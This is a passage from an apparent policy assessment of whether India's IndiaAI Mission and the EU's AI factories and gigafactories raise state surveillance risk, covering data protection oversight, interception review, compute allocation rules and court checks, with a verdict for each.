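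Suppliers are unlikely to restrain this kind of use. Indian cloud companies operate under Indian law, depend on the mission for customers and could be ordered to cooperate. None is known to have refused a government request over surveillance.

#### The Data Protection Board and the interception committee

The Data Protection Board can investigate breaches and impose fines of up to 2.5 billion rupees (nearly $30 million), but it cannot act against an exempt agency. The central government appoints its members for two-year terms and can reappoint them, so members who want a second term have a reason not to upset ministers. The technology ministry's top official leads the committee that selects the ordinary members. The same ministry runs the IndiaAI Mission and supervises the Aadhaar authority, both of which the Board may have to investigate.

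In India, a senior official approves phone and internet interception, and a committee of other officials reviews the approval afterwards. In 2018 a government-appointed panel under a retired judge, B.N. Srikrishna, found that this committee met once every two months and had 15,000 to 18,000 orders to review each time, too many to examine properly in a day or two.

The courts are more independent, but they have struggled to get information from the government. In 2021 India's Supreme Court set up an expert committee to investigate whether the government had used Israeli spyware against journalists and politicians. The committee found malware on five of the 29 phones it examined but could not establish that it was the Israeli spyware. The chief justice said the government had not cooperated.

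#### Verdict on India

The IndiaAI Mission currently adds little to the risk. The joined databases and the exemptions are more serious, and cheap language models make both more useful to an agency that wants to screen many people.

A law requiring a judge's approval before security agencies search across databases would lower the risk more than any change to the chip programme. The Supreme Court has suggested something similar for Aadhaar disclosures. A broad exemption for the police and home ministry agencies would be the clearest sign of greater risk.

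The judgment that the mission adds little to surveillance would no longer hold if allocation records listed police projects using the subsidised chips. The more alarming judgment, about the intelligence grid, would look wrong if the grid's logs contained only searches for named suspects, each with a case number, and an outsider had checked a sample.

Assessors will disagree most about how far India's courts will restrain the state. The Supreme Court recognised privacy as a fundamental right in 2017 and then cut back the state's largest identity system, which is more than most courts have done. In early 2026 it received petitions against parts of the data protection act. An assessor who expects the court to narrow the act's exemptions could reasonably rate India's risk much lower. However, the 2019 amendment and the spyware inquiry are reasons to doubt that the government would fully comply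 with such a ruling.

### The European Union

The EU's AI factories are public supercomputing centres that also offer companies advice and training. By October 2025 the EU had chosen 19 of them in 16 member states. They work through EuroHPC, a body the EU shares with national governments. The EU also plans up to five gigafactories, each with about 100,000 advanced chips and funded mostly by private investors.

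#### What the factories hold

Users upload most of the data in an AI factory, such as text for language models, weather records or images of machine parts. Some projects include personal data, such as medical scans. The operators are mainly universities and national computing centres. Police with a valid order could demand a file from an operator, but they could usually get the same data more easily from its original owner.

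This could change, because the European Commission wants the factories to offer "data labs" where users can combine and clean datasets. From 2029, a separate EU law will let approved researchers analyse health records from across the continent. The law requires them to work in a secure environment and bans decisions that harm individual patients. An assessor should find out which factories will process these records and whether the ban covers police.

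The EU does have large linked databases about people, but a different agency, eu-LISA, runs them. They cover visas, asylum claims, border crossings and police alerts, and a shared biometric service compares fingerprints and faces across several of them. Most of the people in them come from outside the EU. These databases are a stronger reason to worry about European surveillance than the AI factories are.

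#### Who gets computing time

EuroHPC's "fast lane" award for AI companies provides up to 50,000 chip-hours for up to three months, enough to run 230 chips for nine days. The developers of TildeOpen, the European model with the filtered Russian text, won a larger award of two million hours on LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland. That would run 230 chips for about a year, although LUMI's chips are older and slower. A surveillance project could therefore fit within a large award, but its staff would have to describe it to reviewers and apply again when the time ran out.

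The calls are open to companies, universities and public bodies, generally for civilian purposes. This should exclude weapons research, but policing is civilian, and the EU already funds research on police technology through other programmes. No EU-wide rule appears to specify whether police or intelligence agencies are eligible.

National governments control much of the computing time on EuroHPC supercomputers. The EU's share of each machine depends on how much of the cost it paid, up to half, and the host country and its partners allocate the rest under their own rules. An intelligence service that could not obtain computing time through a EuroHPC call might ask its own government for it. It is unknown how many countries would allow this.

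The gigafactories pose a greater surveillance risk. One with 100,000 chips could run a large model on video from about 1.8 million cameras at one frame per second. Its private owners would want paying customers, and an interior ministry could be an attractive one.

#### Models, refusal and control

European projects mostly aim at languages that American models handle badly, and several publish their models for anyone to test. Chatham House lists OpenEuroLLM, a family of multilingual models designed for transparency. TildeOpen's developers disclosed their topic filter. There is no public evidence that a European government has ordered developers to make one of these models leave something out, but few people have looked.

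There is also no public case of an AI factory helping police to find or punish anyone. That is mildly reassuring, because researchers and engineers from many countries use these machines and could notice an odd project, but less so for the national shares, which get less outside attention.

The chip makers can't see what runs on the machines, so any refusal would have to come from the computing centres. A university that operates a supercomputer can turn down a project, and its staff can talk to the press. A government could pressure a centre at home but would find it harder to influence the centres in the other 15 countries.

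#### Overseers and their limits

Independent data protection authorities supervise the centres, and residents can go to court. The AI Act also limits some police uses of AI. The main gap is national security, which the EU treaties leave to each member state. An intelligence service using its country's share of a supercomputer would therefore answer only to national overseers.

A dispute over Europol, the EU's police agency, shows another weakness. The European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees EU bodies, found that Europol was keeping huge datasets on people with no established link to crime, and in January 2022 he ordered it to delete such data. That June, lawmakers changed Europol's rules so that it could keep much of what it already had. He challenged the change in court and lost on procedural grounds. His order was binding, but a parliament and 27 governments could still undo much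 of its effect, though they had to do so in public.

The EU has also approved 13 "antennas", national offices that give users remote access to an AI factory. One is in Serbia, a non-EU country whose authorities have searched journalists' phones. Nothing suggests that Serbian police have applied for computing time, but an assessor should still ask who checks the purpose of projects submitted through the antennas.

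#### Verdict on the EU

The AI factories currently add little to the power of European states over their residents. They give users computing power for limited projects and do not hold population records.

A permanent connection between an AI factory and a police, border or telecoms database would raise the risk more than any number of extra chips. An EU rule against such connections, covering national shares and gigafactories too, would disrupt little if adopted now, before anyone depends on such a connection.

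The verdict depends on incomplete allocation lists. It would no longer hold if national records showed that interior ministries or intelligence services had standing access, or if a gigafactory signed a long contract with such a body. An assessor could also reasonably object that the EU is the wrong unit to judge, because a country with weak courts and a government that wants to identify protesters may deserve a much worse verdict than its neighbours, even if it uses the same machines under the same European rules. Anyone judging a particular factory should therefore ask the seven questions again about the country that hosts it.
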